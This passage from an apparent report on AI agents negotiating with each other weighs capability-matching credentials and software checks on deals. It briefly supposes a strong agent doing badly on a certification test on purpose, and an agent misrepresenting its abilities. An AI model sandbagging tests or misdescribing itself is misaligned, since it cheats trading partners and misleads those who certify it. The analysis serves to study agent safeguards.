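Pattison and colleagues describe a credential system that would let people's agents deal only with agents of similar capability, though they doubt that agentic inequality has an easy solution. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that a stronger agent is better placed to find a flaw in its partner and build a strategy around it, which is the argument for matching agents by capability. Matching would have helped GPT-5 Mini, which earned $95 less per negotiation against GPT-5.2 than against a copy of itself.

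Matching Qwen3-30B with its own copy would have hurt it, since it did better with GPT-4.1, both with and without automatic transfers. The lower-scoring people in Proto and colleagues' experiment also earned less when they played only among themselves. Matching seems to protect weak models that bargain badly but harm those that can't sustain cooperation with each other.

Equal capability doesn't guarantee equal treatment. GPT-4.1's gains left Haiku worse off, even though Wyse and colleagues class both models as strong. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, differences between providers' flagship models shifted the division of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points, about as much as a difference in product tier within one provider. A credential based on capability alone would not detect these differences.

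Someone would also have to certify the agents. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) explains why agents' descriptions of themselves aren't enough. Its example is an agent that advertises legal summaries but runs on a small model, which writes fluent prose but mixes up which party indemnifies which. Customers can't tell this advertisement from an honest one, so providers who invest in reliability earn nothing extra and the market drives them out. Matching would also let the owner of a strong agent profit by having it do badly on the test, so that it meets weaker partners. Even with honest certificates, matching would be awkward in ordinary commerce, since a shopper with a cheap agent may need to buy from a company with an expensive one.

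### Checking contracts automatically

A simpler proposal keeps the same pairing of models and has ordinary software check each deal before it binds the owner. *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), which presents a design for agents that negotiate with several sellers at once, recommends enforcing price caps outside the language model, separating tentative from binding actions, and keeping logs that people can audit.

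Such a check requires no knowledge of the other agent, and no argument can override its limit. It also helps the weakest models most, since the cheapest models signed nearly all the loss-making contracts in the supply-chain negotiations.

But the check stops only deals that are worse than no deal. It still allows a lopsided split of the surplus, so it would not prevent most of GPT-5 Mini's losses to GPT-5.2. The owner could set a tighter cap, such as $50 for an item worth $60 to the buyer, but the software would then reject a price of $52, which would have left the buyer $8 better off.

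The check also depends on an estimate of what the deal is worth. This is easy for a seller with known costs but harder for a buyer who must predict future sales, and if the same weak model makes the estimate, it could repeat the mistake that the check should catch. The cap also needs to be kept from the seller. Several buyers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment told the seller how much they could spend, and a strong seller with that information can ask for the full amount.
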